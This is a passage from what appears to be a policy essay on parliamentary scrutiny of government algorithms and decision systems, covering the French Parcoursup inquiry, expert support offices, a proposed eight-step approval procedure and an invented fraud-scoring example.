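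The Cato Institute, however, describes the findings on state legislative review as mixed, and cites a survey in which agency officials rated governors' oversight as more effective than legislators'. Together, the studies make it plausible that well-resourced legislatures restrain the executive, but none measures whether staff helped a committee find a mistake in a particular rule.

### Four kinds of expert support

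| Office | Staff | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995 | 143 full-time when it closed | About 750 studies over its lifetime |
| Science and technology team of the US Government Accountability Office, since 2019 | About 50 at first, later more than 100 | Technology assessments, audits and advice to Congress |
| Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, since 1989 | A small team, helped by doctoral students on placements | Mainly four-page briefings |
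| Lawyers to Britain's Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments | A small legal team | Checks on the legal form of every instrument the committee considers |

In 1983 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the research on lie detectors, which resemble modern risk scores, and found very little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress banned most private employers from using them for that purpose, although it exempted government. The review was not the only reason for a law passed so much later, but it gave members an independent answer to the central question of whether the test worked.

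Studies of this kind often took more than a year, far longer than the usual 40 days for objecting to a British instrument. The British science office works faster by summarising existing research. OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 10* (2018) records that the office's format impressed French legislators, who adopted a similar four-page note that year. Such a note can explain how risk scores work in general, but legislators will not learn from it that a particular score puts everyone under 21 outside the low-risk band.

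The Government Accountability Office is better placed to examine particular systems because it audits federal agencies. In 2021 it published a framework for checking government AI, covering governance, data, performance and monitoring. But an audit usually comes after a system is already in use, when it is harder to reject.

The Joint Committee's lawyers have the most useful method of the four, because they ask the same questions about every instrument, whether or not a member has shown interest in it. Nobody at Westminster has the equivalent job of testing every formula against a set of awkward cases.

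### The French inquiry into university admissions

France offers a good example of what technical expertise can add in a single morning. Its parliamentary science office, OPECST, has 18 deputies and 18 senators. On 16 November 2017 it held a hearing on government algorithms, particularly Admission Post-Bac, the national system that matched school-leavers with higher education courses. Cédric Villani, a deputy and Fields Medal-winning mathematician, chaired the session on admissions. The 19 speakers included the system's designer, economists, officials and a student representative.

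About 650,000 people used the system in 2017, and each could rank up to 24 choices. Public anger centred on its lotteries. Villani and Longuet (2018) explain in *Les algorithmes au service de l'action publique* that enrolment in courses that were not allowed to select students on merit had risen by almost 50 per cent in four years. When such a course was full, the law let officials rank applicants only by home, family situation and preferences. Officials then drew lots among those still tied.

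The hearing uncovered a less visible fault. The system relied on a matching method developed by the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley. In the textbook version, every student first applies to the course at the top of their list. Each course provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest, who apply to their next choice and may displace someone there. No place is final until the applications stop. Ranking a competitive course first therefore does not reduce a student's chances at courses lower on their list, so students can list courses in their true order of preference.

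The ministry spoiled this by letting an applicant's own list affect their rank for a course. Suppose law and history have one place each. Ana wants law most and history second, while Ben wants only history. A stronger candidate takes the law place. Ana ranks above Ben for history on the ordinary ranking, so she gets that place. But if the history course ranks applicants who listed it first above everyone else, Ben gets the place and Ana gets nothing. She would have got the history place if she had falsely listed it as her first choice.

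Villani told colleagues in February 2018 that he had learned of this rule at the hearing. The university presidents' conference had asked for it, and the ministry had agreed despite protests from the system's programmers. Senator Stéphane Piednoir, who had used the system in his job, objected that courses never saw applicants' preference lists. Villani replied that the software used the lists in a way no human could see, and that the higher education minister's chief of staff had confirmed this. The law mentioned preferences, which gave the ministry some basis for the rule, but Villani and Longuet considered its interpretation doubtful.

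The finding led to a change in the law. Parliament was already considering a bill to replace the system with Parcoursup, and Villani proposed an amendment to it. French law already provided for access to government source code, but Villani told OPECST that source code is usually unreadable even for professionals. The amendment therefore required the ministry to publish a summary of the specification and the algorithm as well. Both chambers accepted the amendment.

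However, the inquiry did not end the old system. According to the government's account in Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu*, a ruling by the data protection regulator and the annulment of the circular allowing lotteries had already made it unusable. Villani acknowledged at the start of the hearing that the ministry had made its choices, and the government presented its bill six days later. Parcoursup also removed the distortion by no longer asking applicants to rank their choices, but the ministry's representative announced that change at the hearing.

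Meanwhile, some of the important decisions moved to the universities, which had to rank Parcoursup applicants themselves. Some used their own formulas. In July 2018 a deputy asked the ministry about the selection criteria (Peu, *Algorithmes « locaux » de Parcoursup*, 2018), and the answer appeared six months later. In 2019 the education ombudsman was still recommending that the authorities publish the main rules behind individual decisions, including the criteria and their weights (AEF info, *Parcoursup*, 2019).

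The science office followed up its work with a second hearing in November 2018, where an official promised that the first phase of admissions would in future end by late July (AEF info's *L'amélioration permanente doit devenir la règle de Parcoursup* (2018)). Three witnesses from the first hearing also joined the new system's ethics and scientific committee, which reports to parliament. *Rapport au parlement du Comité Ethique et Scientifique de Parcoursup* (Lenoir, Berry and colleagues) assesses the system's first year.

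An expert chair and well-chosen witnesses found a rule that an experienced user of the system had missed. The same hearing a few years earlier, when ministers could still have dropped the rule and kept the system, might have spared many applicants the consequences.

### O'Keefe's congressional AI office

O'Keefe proposes a permanent Congressional AI Research Office to give Congress this kind of expertise. It would employ technologists in separate majority and minority teams, with some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the minority's share would be strongly protected. O'Keefe does not estimate how many people the office would need.

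Its staff would run some tests themselves but rely heavily on tests by agencies and outside groups, so they would need enough skill to judge whether those tests were sound. They would also examine how the developers had built a system. O'Keefe thinks it would be unwise for Congress to depend on the government's AI testing centre, because the centre belongs to the branch that Congress would be scrutinising.

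The Office of Technology Assessment instead had a single neutral staff, overseen by a board with equal numbers from each party. A new Republican majority looking for budget cuts still ended its funding in 1995. O'Keefe's design would give both parties a reason to keep the office. It would also give the minority, which usually has the most reason to look for faults, the means to find them.

Members might get two sets of facts and choose the one they preferred. Congress could reduce this risk by having the shared staff run the tests and give the results to both parties. The party teams could then argue about what the results meant and ask for further tests.

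### What AI tools could do for a small staff

Parliaments have begun to give their staff AI tools. The US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant from its computers in March 2024 over fears of data leaks, then announced in September 2025 that it would offer it to up to 6,000 staff. In July 2025 Italy's Chamber of Deputies presented three AI tools, including one that helps members draft amendments. These tools mostly help people search, summarise and write. There is little public evidence so far of a parliament using AI to test a specification.

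The task is quite feasible for written formulas, though. Australia's home-care table has only 3,626 possible combinations of its two scores and the yes-or-no answer on compounding factors. A language model can turn the table into a short program that lists every combination and flags sudden jumps in the level of care. The largest jump is at an independence score of 25, where scoring a person one point lower can move them up three levels, for example from level 5 to level 8. Senators could have asked the department why one point mattered so much, and how consistently different assessors would score the same person.

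A programmer could have done this before language models existed, but few committees employ one. AI tools mainly reduce the work of a first attempt. Staff still have to check that the program follows the legal text, by working through a few cases by hand or having a model from another company write a second version. They also need the complete rules. Senators could not have used any tool to work out when compounding factors counted as significant, because the department had left those equations out of the table. For a learned system, staff would need access to the system itself.

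A committee that relied on these tools would also depend on their suppliers. The company that provides its AI assistant may have built the system under review, or may compete with the company that did. A supplier can change its model between tests, so that nobody can repeat the result. With a written formula, staff can avoid this by saving the program the model wrote, which will run without the model. Confidential drafts are harder to handle if they must pass through a company's servers. A parliament could instead run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, but it would need people to maintain it.

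The executive might also put pressure on a supplier that the legislature relied on. The Pentagon showed one way to do this when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, although O'Keefe notes that a federal judge granted the company a preliminary injunction in March 2026. Contracts with more than one supplier would give a legislature some protection.

### Expertise without a reason to object

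Sceptics argue that legislators fail to challenge the executive because they support it, and that better information will not change this. Bolton and Thrower's results partly support this view. The size of committee staffs affected the number of executive orders when the opposing party controlled a chamber, but had no detectable effect when the president's party controlled both. Legislators who agree with the president may have seen nothing to object to, but the result suggests that staff only strengthen opposition that already exists.

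Villani's success fits this pattern. He belonged to the governing party, but earlier governments had created the system he criticised. Before proposing his amendment on Parcoursup, his own government's system, he discussed it with the minister, and the government supported it. Pennsylvania's legislators had an outside technical review of the risk score and did nothing with it. In the European Parliament, where there was no government majority to protect the formula, one member's test helped turn nearly everyone against it.

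Ministers sometimes want to know about faults, though the sceptics assume that finding one always harms the government. Gérard Longuet, the senator who wrote the French report with Villani, told the science office that he had been defence minister when the army introduced a disastrous new software system called Louvois, and that the failure had been "deliberately hidden" from him. He thinks a minister faces the civil service alone and that Parliament is the minister's natural ally. The same common interest helps the Joint Committee's lawyers. No minister wants faulty law, so departments correct drafting errors when the lawyers ask.

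Expert staff could probably do as much about unintended effects, such as two salary payments falling in the same month. A minister can fix a mistake like that without giving up a policy. The Australian government, by contrast, had chosen to remove assessors' power to override the algorithm, and expected restoring it to cost billions. Staff could have told senators about that decision before the launch, but only senators willing to oppose the government could have reversed it.

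## What the cases share, and a procedure built on them

Legislators who examined decision systems differed in more than whether they had expert staff. The table compares nine reviews on five questions.

| Review | Did members see the rules that decide cases? | Did they see effects on people? | Time and expert help | Could they refuse or change the text at a bearable cost? | Do later changes come back? | What the review changed |
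|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British business rates, 2026 | Yes, except the relief for pubs | No worked cases | Six weeks; nobody to test the formula | No, bills would have risen | New regulations do, guidance doesn't | Nothing |
| EU investment sheets, 2016 | Yes | Yes, from a member's own test | Eleven weeks; outside analysts | Yes | The revised act did | Parliament rejected the formula and the Commission revised it |
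| EU border profiling, 2021 | No | No | No recorded debate | Yes, with some delay | Not the risk indicators | Nothing |
| Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, 2015–19 | Yes | Yes | Four years; an outside review | Yes, but it had to adopt some score | The commission writes them | The outcome measure, the threshold and what a flag does |
| Pennsylvania's General Assembly, 2019 | Yes | Yes | 90 days; the same evidence | Yes, but only with both chambers and the governor | New versions do | Nothing |
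| Arkansas home care, 2018 | Yes, but nobody could explain them | Testimony, no overall figures | Ten weeks; witnesses but no testers | No, 1,869 people were waiting for care | New rules do | Perhaps some details of the replacement |
| Australian aged care, 2025 | The scoring table, but not the equations or the override ban | No | Five days, after a year of partial drafts | Hardly, the new system was about to start | New Rules do, manuals don't | Nothing before the launch |
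| Finnish law on automated decisions, 2023 | Only general limits | Nothing from benefit claimants | Four months; lawyers but no engineer | Yes, clause by clause | No | A rewrite of half the bill |
| British self-driving principles, vote due in 2027 | No tests or pass marks | Not so far | Still open | Yes, with delay for companies | New statements do, software doesn't | The vote is still to come |

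The reviews of the investment formula, the Pennsylvania commission's score and the Finnish bill changed the substance of a rule. In all three, members could change or refuse the text without cutting off a service that people depended on. Refusal would have hurt people in the business-rates and Arkansas cases and disrupted care in Australia, and the rules in those cases went through.

Being able to refuse easily was not enough, though. The European Parliament could have blocked the border decision with only some delay, and Pennsylvania's legislators could have stopped the risk score even more easily. Seeing the complete rules was not enough either, as the business-rates debate showed. The investment formula case differed because somebody had demonstrated a fault that members of every party recognised. The French inquiry into university admissions had a similar result after a hearing exposed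 the hidden ranking rule.

Nine cases are too few to prove any of this. Most are known because something went wrong or someone fought the instrument, while many instruments pass every year without either. The cases also differ politically. British ministers usually have a majority and the European Commission has none, although the Australian government got its scoring table through without a majority in the Senate. Members' changes don't always improve a rule, either. Finnish members removed the express duty to test systems. A proper study would take a random sample of formulas before the vote, have staff work through awkward cases for half of them, and compare how often departments corrected the formulas in each half.

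### Eight steps for approving a decision system

The following procedure fits the evidence, but no legislature has tried all of it.

1. The department submits every layer of the specification, including the staff manuals. Australian senators received a scoring table without the manual that stopped assessors departing from it. British immigration law has a similar gap. The House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *Twelfth Report* describes a power that lets the Home Secretary change how the Immigration Rules apply without even telling Parliament. The Home Office has since agreed to notify Parliament of future changes, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Home Office to notify Parliament of future immigration rules concessions*, but the committee still calls the scrutiny unsatisfactory.

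2. Independent testers run the system and report its errors for each group it affects. Pennsylvania's commission compared the score's accuracy across races, but its findings left out the share of each group that the score would flag.

3. Staff work through a dozen awkward individual cases by hand. This is the cheapest step and probably the most useful. It would have exposed the £600 jump in business rates, and the low priority that Australia's table gave to someone with a fast-moving illness.

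4. The committee questions the testers and people who will live with the results. Arkansas recipients knew what five hours of care a day meant in practice, which no table of hours could show.

5. Members can approve part of the system or attach conditions. Finland's committee could insist on changes to one clause, whereas the Arkansas subcommittee could not add an expiry date to a rule it disliked.

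6. The department keeps an alternative ready, so that refusal does not stop a service. Arkansas had no alternative, and its legislators had little real choice by the time they voted.

7. Certain changes return to the committee. The approval should list them: a new threshold, a new source of data, a change to human override, or retraining that raises any group's error rate by more than an agreed amount. Without such a list, a government can alter an approved policy by a route that nobody examines. The Hansard Society's *Prisoner release* gives a recent example. British ministers excluded people convicted of certain offences from an early-release scheme that Parliament had approved, using regulations that receive no parliamentary scrutiny.

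8. The approval expires after about three years, and the department then goes back to the alternative unless members renew it. The evidence for this step is the weakest, because none of the nine reviews included an expiry date. The best argument for it is that Pennsylvania's score still relies on people sentenced between 2004 and 2006.

Britain's super-affirmative procedure, which lets ministers revise a proposal before the vote, already allows most of this. Twelve weeks might be enough, with six for testing and worked cases, three for hearings and three for the department's revisions. In an emergency the system could start at once, but the approval should then lapse after a few months.

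### What a committee would receive for a fraud-detection system

For the invented system that flags benefit claims scoring 60 points or more, the department would hand over the objective, the constraints, the full table of points, the investigators' manual and the exact version of the program. Testers would run the program on 10,000 past claims and show the results separately for people who settled in the country in the past five years. The figures below are invented.

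| Option | Frauds caught, out of 200 | Honest recent arrivals flagged, out of 1,000 | Other honest claimants flagged, out of 8,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at 60 points | 140 | 180 | 480 |
| Flag at 75 points | 90 | 70 | 140 |
| Flag at 60 points, ignoring changes of address | 125 | 80 | 440 |

The higher threshold spares the most people but widens the relative gap between the groups. An honest recent arrival is 3.3 times as likely as another honest claimant to face an investigation at 60 points, and 4.4 times as likely at 75. The points for changes of address push many recent arrivals over the threshold. If the system ignores those changes, it misses 15 frauds, spares 140 honest people and cuts the ratio to 1.6. A committee that could only choose between two thresholds would not see this option.

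The testers should also explain that the past records they rely on will undercount the kinds of fraud that investigators rarely look for. Members could require the department to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims. At the first threshold, 500 such claims would contain only about three frauds, so a reliable estimate of missed fraud would take several thousand checks, nearly all of them on honest people. The committee would have to decide whether the estimate justified investigating so many honest people.

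One of the worked cases might be a woman who has left a violent partner. She has moved three times in a year (12 points) and opened her own bank account (8). Suppose claiming as a single adult adds 20 points and a gap in her work record another 20. Her total is then 60, exactly the score at which the system flags a claim. Under the manual, an investigator first writes to her. But the program takes addresses from the tax office, which may still have her old one. The letter would then go to the home she fled, and her failure to answer would look suspicious. Nobody would find this fault by reading the table of points or the manual alone, but a refuge worker at the hearing might spot it at once.

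Members would then vote on four questions:

1. May the department use a score to choose claims for investigation?
2. If so, which of the three options should it use?
3. Must an official speak to the claimant before any payment stops?
4. Which changes must come back, and when does the approval expire?

If the answer to the first question were no, investigators would keep using tip-offs and random checks to choose claims. The department would probably catch less fraud, but nobody would lose a payment.

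If publishing the table of points would help fraudsters avoid a flag, the committee could read the table in confidence and publish the error rates, the manual and the worked cases. Outsiders need these most to criticise the system.

### How many systems a committee could review

No government publishes a complete count of its decision systems, so any estimate of the workload is rough. The register that Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards cite lists at least 55 in Britain. Departments must also publish records of their algorithmic tools, and Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making* counted 23. A minister told peers in February 2025 that ten more had appeared the week before, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill [HL]* (2024). The minister said the requirement focused first on the 16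 largest departments and some 85 other public bodies. If each introduced or substantially changed one system a year, the committee would have about 100 to consider.

Some formulas are instead set out in statutory instruments. Parliament considers around 1,000 instruments a year, a Conservative peer said in debates on Parallel Parliament. Nobody seems to have counted how many contain a formula that affects individuals. If one in 20 did, that would add about 50 a year to the list.

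A sift could reduce these 150 items to ten full reviews. The table shows the staff time this would need, assuming 220 working days a year.

| Task | Assumption | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|
| Sift | One day for each of 150 items | 150 |
| Full review | Three people for eight weeks, ten times | 1,200 |
| Total | About six full-time staff | 1,350 |

For comparison, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *13th Report of Session 2026–27* (2026) lists a staff of five. Outside testers would cost extra.

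The demand on members' time is also manageable. With three sessions of two and a half hours for each review, ten reviews a year would take 75 hours, or 825 hours of members' time for a committee of 11. MPs already spend more than that on debates that few of them value. In PoliticsHome's *Parliament needs more effective procedures for scrutiny of Statutory Instruments*, Baroness Taylor, a former government chief whip, recalls struggling to find 17 members for each Delegated Legislation Committee, and says the Commons sets up hundreds of these committees every session. Their debates last 30 minutes on average, according to the Hansard Society's *Evidence to the House of Commons Modernisation Committee* (2025), so 200 debates with 17 members each take 1,700 hours of members' time.

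The number of systems could easily grow fivefold as departments adopt AI. The sift would then need two or three people instead of one, and ten full reviews would cover fewer than 2 per cent of the items.

So the choice of which ten to examine matters a great deal. The sift should favour systems that can take away someone's income, care, liberty or right to enter the country, systems whose results officials cannot override, and systems that will soon be hard to refuse because people will depend on them. The Lords committee already does a general version of this. In its October 2026 report, it drew three instruments to the special attention of the House and included short paragraphs on ten others. One of the ten concerned how councils assess people's resources when charging for care, the kind of rule that needs worked examples.

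A sift can miss things. The same committee gave the business-rates formulas only a short paragraph, and Australia's committee on bills did not mention care classification among its opening examples. Choosing two of the ten reviews at random from the items the sift rejected would give departments less reason to make a system sound dull and would show, over several years, what the sift tends to overlook.

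### The Hansard Society's reforms

The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023), a set of 13 reforms for Westminster, also centres on a sift. At present the parent act fixes the procedure for an instrument, often years before anyone has written the instrument. The Society would let a joint committee of MPs and peers choose the procedure instead. The committee would put instruments that raise no important issue in Group A, and ministers could make these into law immediately. Group B instruments would go to permanent Commons committees with specialist staff, which could question ministers, officials and outside groups. If a department failed to supply important information, the joint committee could delay approval.

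The current arrangements often prevent debate even when many MPs want it. Fowler (2023), in *Why MPs need our proposals to reform the delegated legislation system*, describes an order blocking Scottish legislation on gender recognition. Fifty-two MPs from five parties signed a motion against it, but the Commons did not debate the order itself before the time limit passed. By mid-March, MPs had debated only one of the eight negative instruments challenged in this way that session.

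For a formula, the most useful reform would be to make the approval motion amendable. MPs could then approve the text on condition that the minister made a stated change, but they could not rewrite it themselves. For example, they could have accepted the business-rates draft provided that no bill jumped by more than £100 at a size band, and left the drafting to the department. Taylor, who chairs the Society, explains that direct amendment would undermine the point of delegating power to ministers and could send instruments back and forth between the Houses.

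The government's majority could still defeat any condition the minister disliked. But a government backbencher who would never reject tax relief might support a small correction to it. Someone independent would also have to confirm that the revised text met the condition.

A sift would not help much by itself either. When the government accepted one for Brexit legislation, the Hansard Society complained in *Scrutiny of SIs* that the sift merely added a committee to inadequate procedures and left MPs without influence over the substance. According to the Society, later proposals for a general sift stalled because the Commons Procedure Committee could not interest the front benches of both main parties.

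The most disputed reform is a "think again" power that would let the House of Lords withhold approval while the Commons considered peers' concerns. Lord Thomas of Gresford, a Liberal Democrat, proposed a version in a private member's bill in 2024. In debates recorded on Parallel Parliament, the government objected that the power would take up parliamentary time, reopen arguments about the parent act and slow its response to events. It also objected that the unelected Lords could start a process that the elected Commons could not. A Conservative peer feared that the Lords could use the power to obstruct a government.

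Thomas replied that there would be only one round and that the Commons could refuse. He expected peers to use the power about as often as they now pass motions of regret. Nine such motions had succeeded in the previous two sessions, and all the regulations went through unchanged.

For decision systems, the objection about time is weak, because only a few would reach this stage. The objection about the elected House is stronger, but the Society's plan largely meets it by giving MPs conditional approval. The more important issue is what peers would give up in return. The version that ministers discussed in Parallel Parliament (2015) would have replaced the Lords' veto. In a committee transcript published by UK Parliament, Baroness Andrews recalled while questioning a witness that earlier reviews had discussed delay as an addition to the veto. Peers seldom use the veto, but without it a minister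 who had the Commons' support could ignore them completely.

### Impact assessments and audits in court

Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would rely mainly on other institutions. They want the law to require an impact assessment covering equality and human rights, as well as data protection, before the government buys or deploys any automated decision system. The government could not use a system that fell short. Existing models include Canada's questionnaire, the Netherlands' mapping of risks to human rights, and the Council of Europe's method, which includes consultation and repeated reviews.

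Courts would provide a second check. British public authorities already owe judges a "duty of candour", which means disclosing the facts a court needs to decide a case fairly. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards would strengthen this duty with audits of the algorithm, its data and its use, and with technical experts to help judges interpret the audits.

Relying on assessments and courts has clear advantages. Assessments could cover every system, while a committee might review ten a year. They also make the department show that its system is lawful, so claimants don't have to prove it unlawful. Courts can act without a parliamentary majority, and in Arkansas the lawsuits probably did more than the legislators to end the home-care algorithm. In Britain, litigation exposed the defects in Horizon, the Post Office's computer system.

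Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards acknowledge that an assessment can become a box-ticking exercise that makes an unlawful system look respectable. They also acknowledge that courts deal with one claim at a time and, during the pandemic, often deferred to the government without examining its software.

A bill to require such assessments passed the House of Lords in February 2025 and went to the Commons. Its sponsor, Lord Clement-Jones, based it on Canadian practice. According to Parallel Parliament, the government considered the bill unnecessary. The government's minister, Baroness Jones, argued that the records departments must publish already cover risks and alternatives, and that data protection law already requires assessments of high-risk processing. The government had made the records compulsory through policy rather than statute so that it could test and revise them more easily.

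The Conservative opposition supported the aim but thought the bill too prescriptive. Viscount Camrose said assessing every update would be impractical because systems often change daily, and that detailed assessment before purchase was unrealistic for pilot projects. Baroness Lane-Fox, who was sympathetic to the bill, warned that Canada's scheme had been "very heavy and difficult" to introduce. Clement-Jones called it perfectly practical.

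Camrose was right about updates, and the same problem would overwhelm a committee. A list of significant changes solves it in both cases. The government's claim that existing measures are enough is less convincing, because a department fills in its own record and an unfavourable answer does not stop the system. Baroness Freeman, who had managed tools that help patients and doctors choose cancer treatments, pointed out that medical rules had required evidence that those tools worked. She did not think the law required similar evidence for tools used in financial or judicial decisions.

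Lord Tarassenko told peers that AI companies withdraw old versions of their models, after which nobody can reproduce a system's decisions. This creates another difficulty for both audits and committee reviews. By the time a case reached court, the version that made the disputed decision might no longer exist. A government could require suppliers to keep each approved version available for testing, or it could use models that it can run on its own computers.

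Assessments and audits would supply much of what a committee needs, including test results and an outside legal opinion. An assessor could say whether either threshold in the fraud example was unlawful, but if both were lawful, neither the assessor nor a judge would have the authority to decide how many honest people the state should investigate to catch one more fraud. Elected members should make that choice, at least for the systems that affect people most. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards themselves list a parliamentary committee among the bodies that might run the assessments.

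A legislature that can adopt only one of these reforms should probably begin with mandatory assessments. Assessments would stop some unlawful systems even if no committee read them, and a committee without them would depend largely on the department's description. If the legislature later adds a committee vote, the law should state that approval does not limit review by the courts. Arkansas had such a rule, but its Supreme Court still gave weight to the legislators' approval. The committee should therefore also publish a list of what it did and did not examine, so that judges do not mistake a vote on a threshold for a finding that the whole system is sound.
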